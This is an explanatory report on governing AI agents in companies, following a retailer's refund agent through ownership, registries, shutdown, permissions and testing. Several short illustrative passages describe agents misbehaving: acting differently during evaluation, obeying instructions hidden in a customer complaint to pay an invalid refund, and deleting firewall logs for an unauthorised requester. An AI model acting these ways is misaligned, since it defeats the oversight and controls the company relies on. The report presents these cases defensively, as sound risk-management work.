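# Enterprise risk management for AI agents: ownership, shutdown, testing and residual risk

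## How companies manage risk, and what changes when software acts

Enterprise risk management is the practice of identifying what could keep an organisation from meeting its objectives, judging how serious each risk is, and deciding how to respond for the organisation as a whole rather than department by department. It covers financial, legal, operational, safety and cyber security risks, among others, and has recently come to include risks from AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and then takes actions through tools to reach a goal. An agent can send a customer the reply that a chatbot would only draft, and it can also change the customer's record or make a payment.

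Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of how many agents are running.

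### The board, management and the risk cycle

A company's board of directors oversees the managers who run the business. The board decides how much risk the company is willing to take, and of what kind. Management must then control the company's risk-taking "in relation to the agreed level of risk appetite", according to the Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors. Directors work from summaries rather than handling refunds or reading server logs themselves, so they rely on other people to tell them whether a risk is really under control.

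Companies usually manage risk in a cycle. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the cycle into six steps. The *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, lists five activities: identify, assess, manage, monitor and report. The content is nearly the same. A company identifies a risk, assesses it, puts controls on it, compares the remaining risk with the level the board will accept, accepts that remainder or acts on it, and keeps monitoring. A retailer's refund desk, where clerks pay customers back for returned goods, shows how this works.

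Identifying a risk means describing a specific event. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an entry that nobody can analyse. Their better example is a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages the file servers and costs the company revenue. At the refund desk, "fraud" is too broad to count as a risk, but someone can estimate how often a clerk pays refunds on goods that nobody returned and how much that costs.

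Assessment combines those two estimates:

exposure = likelihood × impact

Quinn and colleagues print a sample register (the running record of risks) in which exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. The loss of a portable workstation full of design files has a likelihood of 0.8 and an impact of 0.7, so its exposure is 56%. The theft of a PC from reception is almost as likely, at 0.75, but its impact is 0.1, so its exposure is 7.5%. The imaginary company budgets $275,000 for measures such as encryption and tracking on the workstations, and nothing for the PC. However, a small loss every week and a ruinous one every twenty years can have the same exposure. A loss curve distinguishes them by showing the chance of losing more than each amount. In the guide's illustration, an organisation has a roughly 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

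Inherent risk is the risk a company would face without any controls. Almost every company already has some controls, so nobody has observed its inherent risk, and Quinn and colleagues mostly use "current risk" instead. An estimate of inherent risk is still useful because a director can use it to judge how much the company relies on its controls and how bad things would get if one of them failed.

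A control is any measure that makes a loss less likely or smaller. A limit on how much a clerk can refund without approval is a preventative control, a daily list of unusual refunds is a detective control, and a procedure for recovering mistaken payments is a corrective control. Controls can also create risks. For example, an extra login step that keeps intruders out also slows staff down. The risk that remains after controls are applied is called residual risk, and any estimate of it is only as reliable as the evidence that the controls work.

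The company then compares the residual risk with its risk appetite and tolerance. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk the board is willing to take in pursuit of the company's aims. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies the appetite to one activity. In an email example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite statement wants the service available "during the large majority of a 24-hour period", and the tolerance statement allows no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. The five-minute limit can be checked by timing an interruption, unlike "large majority", which people could interpret differently. Usage varies, and an earlier NIST publication used "risk tolerance" for both ideas, so a director who hears either term would do well to ask for the number.

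If the residual risk falls within tolerance, the company can accept it. If not, the company can mitigate it with more controls, transfer part of the cost to someone else, usually an insurer, or avoid it by giving up the activity. Insurance covers financial losses but doesn't restore customers' trust. Acceptance requires a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to carry a stated residual risk. The company keeps accepted risks on its register and monitors them because their likelihood can change.

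### The three lines

People who run an activity have reasons to report that it is going well. The Three Lines Model, which the IIA revised in July 2026, deals with this by separating roles. The first line is the managers and staff who run the activity, own its risks, and design and operate the controls. The second line is specialists, for example in risk or compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance, meaning a checked opinion on whether the controls work, and takes no management decisions. Internal audit reports to the board, which protects its independence (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

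In practice, the lines overlap. The governance commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026), points out that the 2013 version named security, quality, compliance and others as second-line functions, while the new text gives no examples and defines the second line broadly enough to include much of a head office. Information security designs and runs controls, which is first-line work, but it also advises and challenges. Marks is unsure that the model changes any board decision. That seems too pessimistic in the case of agents. If a security team builds an agent's off switch and also assures the board that it works, the board has no independent evidence that it does, whatever the organisation chart looks like.

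The lines also tend to report separately. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. The survey found that 60% of organisations had not begun to integrate their assurance work or were in the early stages, and 9% had a mature arrangement.

### What an agent is made of

Now let the retailer hand the refund desk to an agent. Customers write in, and the agent decides whether to pay them and pays. No single definition of an agent has won out, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but its breakdown into parts is serviceable. Four of the parts matter most here:

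- The model is usually a language model, which interprets requests and works out the steps. It takes in the customer's complaint and plans what to check.
- The instructions are text in ordinary language that sets the agent's role and limits. In this case they contain the refund policy.
- The memory holds information from earlier conversations or from company documents, such as the customer's past claims.
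- The tools connect the agent to other systems. One tool looks up the order and another sends the money.

Without the payment tool, a wrong conclusion about a refund would just be a wrong sentence on a screen.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which is determined by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself, without human approval, how to reach its goal. It depends on how tightly the instructions prescribe each step and how closely people are involved. That involvement ranges from reviewing and approving every action to letting the agent run on its own and, at most, auditing what it did.

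An agent can have a lot of autonomy but a narrow scope of action, or the reverse. IMDA describes a software engineering agent that can search and read any file on its own initiative but can't change anything, and another that can modify files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The refund agent could investigate claims freely but be unable to pay them, or be able to pay any amount once a clerk approves. IMDA's list of risk factors links the scope of an agent's actions to how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy to how likely a failure is. A company can therefore take away a tool to limit the severity of a failure, or add an approval to make one less likely.

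### What changes when the software acts

Most of the individual faults in AI agents are old. According to IMDA, agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes from six cyber security agencies in the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and is called the "Five Eyes guidance" here. The guidance advises organisations to manage agents within existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. It also acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and several features of agents explain why.

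Companies use agents because they can act between human reviews. If a clerk misunderstands the refund policy, a supervisor may notice by the afternoon, after relatively few mistakes. An agent with the same misunderstanding may apply it to every customer who writes in overnight. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Requiring a person to approve every action becomes less effective over time, because approvers tire of the alerts and start trusting the software by default, a habit known as automation bias.

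The same request can also produce different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the text the model is given, and changing external inputs. Two customers with identical complaints might get different answers. Passing a test once therefore does not guarantee that the agent will pass it again, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is another reason to treat test results with caution.

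Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle part of a task, such as checking a delivery record. Sub-agents may start sub-agents of their own, and the operators (the people who run the agent day to day) cannot always see the whole chain. Operators who believe they are running one agent may be running several, and if they stop that one, the others may keep running.

Finally, one agent's error can spread to others. In IMDA's supply chain example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. The agencies describe a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and whose output other agents trust. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries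 a trusted identity. Agents can also do damage together when each is working as intended. IMDA imagines a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. IMDA and the agencies devised these examples as illustrations, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it happens.

### Four questions about the refund agent

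With the agent in the clerks' place, the risk cycle leads to four questions.

Every risk on the register needs an owner, and at the old refund desk that was the supervisor. The agent has a customer service department that wanted it, an IT team that connected it and perhaps a vendor that supplied it, and each can reasonably assume that one of the others is responsible for it. A wrong payment adds to the confusion if several agents cooperated on it, because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, it is hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error. The agent's owner therefore has to be a named person in the business who answers for its purpose, limits and results.

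Preventative controls will sometimes fail, and the loss then grows with every wrong refund, so it matters how fast the company can stop the agent. A shutdown has to stop the agent, its sub-agents and its pending actions, such as payments already in the queue, and leave the connected systems in a safe state, so closing the chat window is not enough.

If the company lowers its risk estimate because of the shutdown, it needs reason to believe the shutdown works. Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to evaluate controls, and they recommend exercises in which staff practise recognising and responding to an event. If no one has tested the shutdown, the company has little basis for putting the residual risk much below what it would be without a shutdown.

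Even a fast, tested shutdown leaves some residual risk, because the agent will have paid some wrong refunds before anyone reacts. In the scheme that Quinn and colleagues set out, risk officers compare residual risks with the appetite and tolerance that senior leaders have set and propose further action where necessary, but senior management makes the final decision. An engineer who switches on the refund agent without this approval takes on the same risk for the company, with no authority to do so and no record that anyone decided to accept it. Even a proper acceptance does not last indefinitely, because the risk may change when someone gives the agent a new tool or the vendor updates the model.

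## Finding every agent and naming its owner

A company can name an owner only for an agent it knows about, so it starts by searching for its agents. It gives each agent its own identity and a named owner, and records the agent's owner, permissions and status in a registry. It then keeps comparing the registry with what is running and blocks any agent that isn't listed.

### Discovering the agents

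The refund agent is easy to find because a whole department asked for it. Other agents enter a company in several ways and leave traces in different places:

- In-house developers build some. These show up in code repositories, cloud accounts and bills for the use of AI models.
- The company buys others as finished products, which leave contracts and invoices.
- Some arrive inside software the company already uses, when the vendor adds an agent in an update. There may be no new contract, so an administrator has to check each product's settings.
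- Employees set up the rest without approval, often with low-code tools, which let people assemble software without programming. An agent on a private account may leave nothing but an expense claim or some network traffic.

A search can also start from the systems where an agent could do damage. The retailer's payment system has a list of accounts and keys that can send money, and someone can find out who or what uses each one. This finds the dangerous agents first, though it misses agents that only read data.

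Most companies that look for unknown agents seem to find some. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which 82% had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year and 41% had done so more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in a high number. The figure also doesn't show how many agents each company found or what those agents could do.

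In the same survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their agents. Since 82% had found agents they hadn't known about, at least half of the respondents must have reported both. Some may be confident because they had just found the missing agents. Even so, a manager's confidence is weak evidence that the list is complete.

The security vendor Reco found that four in five AI tools run with no IT oversight (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*) and that small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees (Adebayo, 2026, *Shadow AI is already inside your company*). These figures are less useful here because they cover AI tools in general and don't show how many of those tools can take actions.

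Australia's financial regulator, which has no such product to sell, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and was concerned about staff using AI tools outside approved controls (APRA, 2026). Many of the firms relied on written policy or on detecting such use afterwards, but APRA wanted technical restrictions. APRA gives no percentages, but lightly regulated companies are unlikely to do much better.

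### Writing the registry entry

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with 10 practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. Elsayed and Jones work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Nearly all the interviewees wanted a registry of agents. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. The interviewees also wanted a card for each agent listing its owner, developer, abilities, connections and level of autonomy, and evidence that it can reach only what its task requires.

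The entry below fills in most of those fields for the refund agent and adds the people who can stop it and accept its risk. The names and figures are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | AG-0117, live since 2 November 2026 |
| Purpose | Decide claims for returned goods and pay the valid ones |
| Excluded | Goodwill payments, disputed card charges, business customers |
| Owner | Dana Ortiz, head of customer service; deputy Tom Becker |
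| Operator | Sam Reid, customer systems lead, and the on-call engineer |
| Risk reviewer | Priya Nair, operational risk |
| May order a stop | Ortiz, Becker, Reid, the on-call engineer, the security duty manager |
| Accepts residual risk | Helen Marsh, chief operating officer; acceptance ends 31 January 2027 |
| Provider | Refund platform from an outside vendor, running on another company's model; version recorded at launch |
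| Identity | Its own account and certificate, which no other software uses |
| Tools and permissions | Read orders, delivery records and the refund policy; send money to the original payment card only |
| Autonomy | Pays up to $100 per claim alone; a clerk approves anything larger |
| Data | Names, addresses and order history; no full card numbers |
| Sub-agents | One delivery checker per claim, read-only, expires after ten minutes |
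| Connected systems | Payments, orders, stock, customer email |
| Logs | Every tool call, under the claim number, kept for two years |
| Shutdown | Written procedure in place; no drill yet, first due 15 January 2027 |
| Next review | 31 January 2027, or on any change of owner, model, tool or limit |

An entry like this can also expose a problem, in this case that the agent already makes payments to customers although nobody has practised stopping it.

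Elsayed and Jones want software to fill in the cards automatically, because a form typed at launch soon goes out of date. That works for permissions and connections, but software can't determine whether the named owner has agreed to take responsibility for the agent, so a person has to confirm that.

The large platforms offer their own registries, but *AGL-1*, an independent white paper (Sure, 2026), notes that these governance tools remain specific to each vendor. A company that runs agents on several platforms will therefore have several partial lists and needs one that covers them all.

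### Giving each agent its own identity

The registry is of little use in an investigation unless the company can match logged actions to its entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificate. The refund agent signs its payment request with a private key, and the payment system checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the log records that AG-0117 sent the money.

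Common practice falls well short of that. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, with 228 respondents, and names no sponsor for it. The survey found that 43% of organisations used shared or generic accounts, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. The shares overlap because many organisations do more than one of these.

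If five agents share an account, the log can't show which one made a payment, and revoking one agent's access revokes it for all five. An agent that runs under an employee's identity can usually reach everything the employee can. A healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones how this can expose patient records. Someone with access to the records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who doesn't have access, and the colleague can then get the records through the agent.

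IMDA proposes that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would not prevent the healthcare leak, because the agent's creator had access. The agent, or the system it queries, must also check what the person making the request is allowed to see. IMDA also asks organisations to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, which would at least make the leak visible afterwards.

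In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, the agents in a project share one identity by default until someone publishes them. Each published agent then gets its own. A company that uses Foundry should make sure that no agent still in development can reach live payments.

### Separating the roles that "owner" blurs

An identifier shows that an agent took part in something. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that registration can also connect the agent to whoever is accountable for it. In a company, that should be one person, but "owner" can refer to several people.

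In Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, its identity service for agents, an "owner" is an optional technical administrator. Every agent identity must also have a "sponsor", who answers for the agent's purpose. If a director is told that all agents have owners, "owners" could mean administrators. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) avoids this problem by listing the business owner, system owner, system administrator, control assessor and authorizing official separately.

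For the refund agent, the roles divide as follows:

| Role | Who | What they do | Must not also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Sets the purpose and limits, answers for results | Risk reviewer or risk accepter |
| Operator | Customer systems lead | Runs the agent and carries out a stop | Risk reviewer or risk accepter |
| Risk reviewer | Operational risk manager | Challenges the risk estimate and checks the controls | Any other role that decides about the agent |
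| Person who may order a stop | Several people, at least one always on duty | Orders a stop without asking anyone | The risk reviewer |
| Risk accepter | Chief operating officer | Accepts or refuses the residual risk | Owner, operator or risk reviewer |

The most important separation, which follows from the Three Lines Model, is that the risk reviewer must not own or run the agent. NIST's guidance on assessing controls requires an independent assessor for systems in its moderate and high categories, and an agent that makes payments overnight should have one too. The reviewer also shouldn't accept the risk, because someone who has accepted a risk has a reason to avoid finding out later that it was larger than they thought.

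Someone other than the agent's owner should accept the residual risk, because the owner's department gets the benefit while the whole company would bear any loss. The larger the possible loss, the more senior that person must be. In a small company, one person can be both owner and operator, but the agent then has neither when that person is away.

Many people should be able to order an agent stopped, though restarting it can wait for its owner. Stopping a refund agent unnecessarily slows refunds for a few hours, which is better than letting it make more wrong payments while staff wait for one particular manager to wake up.

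IMDA outlines a division of responsibilities in which leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and monitor, cyber security teams set baseline protections, and users report problems. It also gives a more specific example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, for a system that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is responsible for appropriate use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the development unit handles changes to the model, and subject specialists approve the text. The example does not include anyone who can order the system to be stopped. This omission matters little for drafts that people read before using, but it would be serious for a system that makes payments.

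When an agent does something unwanted, only 18% of organisations in the survey that Help Net Security describes hold business or product owners responsible. Another 28% hold security or IT responsible, 25% hold development or engineering responsible, and 15% are unsure. Security teams can contain an incident, but they didn't decide to let software pay refunds.

### Comparing the registry with what is running

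A registry starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the registry with live agents and denying access to any agent or key that is not in it.

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a way to automate the comparison. A scheduled program reads the activity records that AI systems send to the company's monitoring tools and looks up each source in the registry. If it finds an unknown system, it creates an entry marked "pending review" and flags that the system needs an owner and a risk level. It saves a record of every scan, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can verify that the scans took place. But the program detects only systems that report to those monitoring tools, so it will miss an agent that an employee runs on a private account.

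The comparison also reveals registered agents that have stopped running. Their accounts may still work for anyone who obtains the credentials, so the company should withdraw that access. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token funded had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent may also no longer match its entry, for example because a developer gave it another tool. It then needs a new review, even if its name and number are unchanged.

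Blocking works best inside the systems that agents use. The retailer's payment system can refuse every software key that doesn't belong to an agent with "live" status. It has to check the status because an unknown agent automatically gets a "pending review" entry, and would get through if the system checked only for an entry. An agent that logs in as an employee would still get through because the system can't tell the two apart, which is another reason to forbid borrowed identities.

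Strict blocking may break a harmless script that the warehouse depends on, and employees who expect a long approval process may move their agents to private accounts. A company can reduce both problems by blocking first where agents can pay, delete or publish, and by giving the owners of low-risk agents a short form and a deadline.

### When the owner leaves

Suppose Ortiz takes a job elsewhere. The agent goes on paying refunds, and nothing about its behaviour suggests that anything has changed.

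Microsoft's documentation shows how easily responsibility for an agent can get lost when its sponsor leaves. The Microsoft Entra overview says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless the customer sets up notifications, nobody is alerted to the transfer and the agent keeps its permissions. A third Microsoft page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow, so it is unclear how automatic the transfer is. Customers should test this by simulating a sponsor's departure.

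Departing staff leave agents behind often enough that Microsoft has built a feature for managing them. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced tools for finding, reviewing, blocking or deleting these agents. Microsoft planned to let admins assign new owners about a month later.

Expiry dates offer better protection than a transfer that nobody notices. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can set an end date for an agent's access. The sponsor gets a reminder, and if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access and stops, which somebody will notice. The retailer should also make the handover part of its leaving procedure. If no successor accepts the role in writing before Ortiz's last day, either the deputy should take over or the agent should stop.

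### When several agents cause one error

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of a payment error that no one can trace. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each do a limited part of the work. The logs are fragmented, the agents' reasoning is opaque, and the fault may lie in how the agents interacted.

The same thing could happen at the refund desk if the retailer split the work among three agents. The retrieval agent fetches last year's policy, which allowed returns for 60 days instead of the current 30. The planning agent applies that policy correctly and approves a claim made on day 45. The execution agent pays the approved amount. If each agent had a different owner, all three owners could show that their agent had handled its input properly.

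The retailer therefore needs one owner for the whole refund process. Ortiz can answer to the customer and order a stop before anyone knows the cause, because her responsibility doesn't depend on which component failed. The operators of the individual agents can then investigate.

They will need records for that, and the agencies recommend a unified log of all interactions between agents. For refunds, the log should record the claim number at every step, along with each agent's identity and the policy version it used. Practitioners also told Elsayed and Jones that they wanted dependency graphs. These map the tools and other agents each agent connects to, so an investigator can see what else the error may have reached.

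Few companies are sure they could complete such an investigation. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders in which 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. The survey, run by the security vendor Arkose Labs, measured confidence and did not test anyone's logs.

### When the provider controls the model

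The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. Its platform vendor built the agent on another company's model, and a payment firm supplies one of the tools. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with cloud computing, where the vendor secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. With agents, the companies involved also have to settle who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

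The responsibilities section of IMDA's framework lists model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. One organisation may fill several of these roles. The deployer remains accountable for what its agents do. It should use contracts to assign responsibility for security, performance and data protection, and if the contracts leave gaps, it should reconsider whether the agent fits its risk tolerance. It should also ask the provider to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to offer features such as separate identity tokens and logs of tool calls. If the provider can't do this, IMDA suggests switching to another product, building in-house or giving the agent less to do.

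Changes to the model are especially hard to manage. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, warn that providers may update a model without notice, which changes the agent's behaviour. They want contracts to include notice of changes, audit rights and clear liability. APRA found limited evidence of such terms even at large financial institutions, and a mid-sized retailer has less bargaining power than a bank.

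The retailer can still do a lot without the vendor's help. It can run the same set of sample claims every morning and compare the decisions with the previous day's, allowing for some natural variation. It also owns the payment key, so it can lower the agent's limit or revoke the key. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, restricts agents that come with purchased software to the vendor's own system by default, which limits what an unexpected change can affect.

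### When an agent starts other agents

A retailer's refund agent starts a sub-agent to check a delivery record. Thousands of these sub-agents may run in a day, each for a few seconds, so a full register entry for each would be pointless. The retailer can instead register the type of sub-agent and give each copy a temporary credential with narrower permissions than the refund agent's.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and leaves a record. With those records, an investigator can trace any action back through the sub-agent to AG-0117, and then to Ortiz. IMDA would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent or to a department. Either works as an intermediate link, but the chain has to end with a person who can be reached at night.

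The technology isn't fully ready. IMDA says existing authentication systems usually assume a single individual and work poorly when sub-agents start further sub-agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry to address the related problem of how an outside company can verify a sub-agent's credential. The US centre working on practical guidance was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" here means "super intelligence"). Until better systems exist, the simplest precaution is to prevent sub-agents from starting others and to cap how many can run at once.

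### Does a named owner become a scapegoat?

Ortiz didn't choose the model, can't inspect it and doesn't manage the engineers. If the agent pays out a huge sum overnight, everyone else can blame her because her name is in the registry. On this view, naming one owner makes the company look accountable while hiding the people who actually control the agent.

Some ordinary software settings, combined with a transfer that nobody notices, can leave someone responsible for an agent they have never heard of. In Microsoft's system, a person who creates an agent can become its sponsor automatically if nobody names another. The separate "manager" role carries responsibility for an agent but no power to modify or delete it.

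The company should give the owner authority before making her responsible for the agent. Ortiz should be able to refuse the launch, reduce the agent's tools and limits, see its logs and order a stop without asking permission. None of these powers requires engineering skill. Microsoft's sponsors, for example, can disable an agent although they can't reconfigure it. Ortiz should also accept the role in writing, and be free to decline it if the company won't give her those powers.

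Separate roles also protect Ortiz, who answers only for the agent's purpose and limits and for her response to warnings. Nair answers for the quality of the review, Marsh for accepting the remaining risk, and the vendor for the duties in its contract. Without a named owner, Ortiz and everyone else might escape blame, and nobody would have had the job of noticing the problem.

This reply works only if owners have time to do the job. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that deployers can find it difficult to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions. A manager listed as the owner of sixty agents probably isn't supervising them all. A board can check how many agents each owner has, and whether that owner has ever delayed a launch, cut a permission or ordered a stop. If an owner has dozens of agents and has never done any of these, the scapegoat objection probably applies to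 that company.

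## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

Dana Ortiz, who owns the refund agent, can cut its tools and limits, so she has to decide before launch what those limits should be. For each action, the company can let the agent act alone, make it ask a person first, or give it no means of taking that action.

The company should also consider whether the task needs an agent. IMDA notes that fixed-rule software suits some jobs better. If the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel and the claim is within 30 days, a simple program can pay the refund, and it will treat identical claims the same way. An agent is more useful when a complaint needs interpreting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of that advice rules out an agent that pays out money and handles customers' addresses,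 so a retailer that goes ahead should record why it considers the risk low enough.

### Classifying each action

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Companies already estimate impact and likelihood for their other risks. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the action. The ratings below are made up, but the limits match the agent's registry entry.

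| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can the retailer undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order and its delivery record | Low | Low | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Acts alone |
| Email the customer a decision | Low | Medium | No, but it can send a correction | Acts alone, with standard wording |
| Refund up to $100 to the original card | Low for one, high for thousands | Medium | Only by asking for the money back | Acts alone, within hourly and daily limits |
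| Refund more than $100 to the original card | Medium | Medium | Only by asking for the money back | A clerk approves |
| Refund to a different card | High | High, because fraudsters will ask for it | Rarely | None; the tool doesn't allow it |

IMDA gives payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the retailer required approval for every payment, a clerk would have to approve each refund and the agent would save little work. Letting the agent pay small refunds without approval is defensible only if another control limits how many it can pay.

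Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, also asks whether a person could realistically review the action. It scored every type of internal IT request this way. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos considers the actions in the first group fully reversible and audits a sample of them biweekly. That seems optimistic for password resets, because if one lets an intruder in, a second reset can't undo whatever the intruder has already read.

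### Deriving risks from capabilities

A table of actions covers only the harms that someone thought of. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out a more systematic method called the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework. Two of them work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their method starts from what an agent can do, because many different tools provide the same ability and a single tool can provide several. It has five steps:

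1. List the agent's capabilities, such as "business transactions", delegating to other agents or running code. Add its components (model, instructions, tools and memory) and its design, including access controls and monitoring.
2. Look for ways each of these could fail. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Link each failure to a harm, such as a data breach or fraud.
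3. Rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and set aside those below the company's thresholds.
4. Apply the controls listed for each remaining risk. Some are mandatory, some can be adapted, and some are recommended only for high-risk systems.
5. Assess the residual risk and add measures if it is unacceptable.

One risk for the refund agent combines "business transactions" with manipulation by an outsider. A customer could hide instructions to the agent in a complaint, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent could pay an invalid claim. The retailer might rate this risk 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood. It could then filter incoming messages for hidden instructions and set a payment limit that the agent can't change.

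Khoo and colleagues apply their method to two hypothetical systems. A research agent starts with 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these call for 17 controls. A coding agent starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its company set the likelihood threshold at 3. The number of risks that remain therefore depends heavily on the thresholds. A risk must reach both, so a company could set aside a catastrophic risk it considers unlikely. Keeping every risk with the top impact score would be safer. The method helps different teams consider the same list of risks, but Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work.

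### Setting permissions and limits

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a software update agent broad permission to change files. Someone who has no authority to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

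Telling the agent to leave the logs alone would have been a weak safeguard, because a model can misread an instruction or an attacker can persuade it to ignore one. IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces. For example, if the refund tool has no field for a new card number, the agent can't send money to a different card, even if a customer persuades it to try.

The system should check permissions on every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, access that Ortiz withdraws at noon may still work all afternoon. The agencies also say that agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

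Even with a limit of $100 per claim, the agent could pay $90 three times on the same order, or pay $100 to a thousand different people. The payment system therefore also needs limits on the total per order, the number of payments per hour and the total per day. The daily limit also caps the loss if everything else fails. Past refunds are a reasonable basis for setting these limits. If small refunds came to $40,000 on the busiest day so far, a daily limit of $50,000 leaves some room, and an agent that reaches it by mid-morning has probably gone wrong. Claims that exceed any of these limits can wait for a clerk.

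According to IMDA, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, authorises each month's run of the payroll agent and sets a ceiling for that run of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation, and blocks and logs anything outside it. The authorisation covers only one run, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

### Testing how the agent behaves

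An agent can stay within its limits and still make bad decisions. IMDA recommends testing several aspects of its behaviour before launch:

- Task accuracy is whether the agent reaches the right result, such as refusing a claim made on day 45 under a 30-day policy.
- Policy adherence is whether it follows the required procedure and asks for approval when it should.
- Correct tool use is whether it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs.
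- Robustness is how it copes with errors and unusual cases, such as a delivery system that is down.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might refund a valid claim without opening the delivery record. The customer gets the right amount, but the agent has skipped the check that would catch a claim from someone who never returned the item. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report, similarly points out that an agent can satisfy the user while violating policy, or call the right tool under the wrong authority.

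In section 2.3.2 of its framework, IMDA advises companies to test the whole workflow as well as the final output, and to test agents both separately and together. The test environment should resemble the live one as closely as is safe, so the retailer might use a copy of its order system and a payment tool that moves no money. Testers should run each case several times and vary its wording slightly. An ordinary program can check whether the agent requested the correct amount, while people or another model assess its reasoning.

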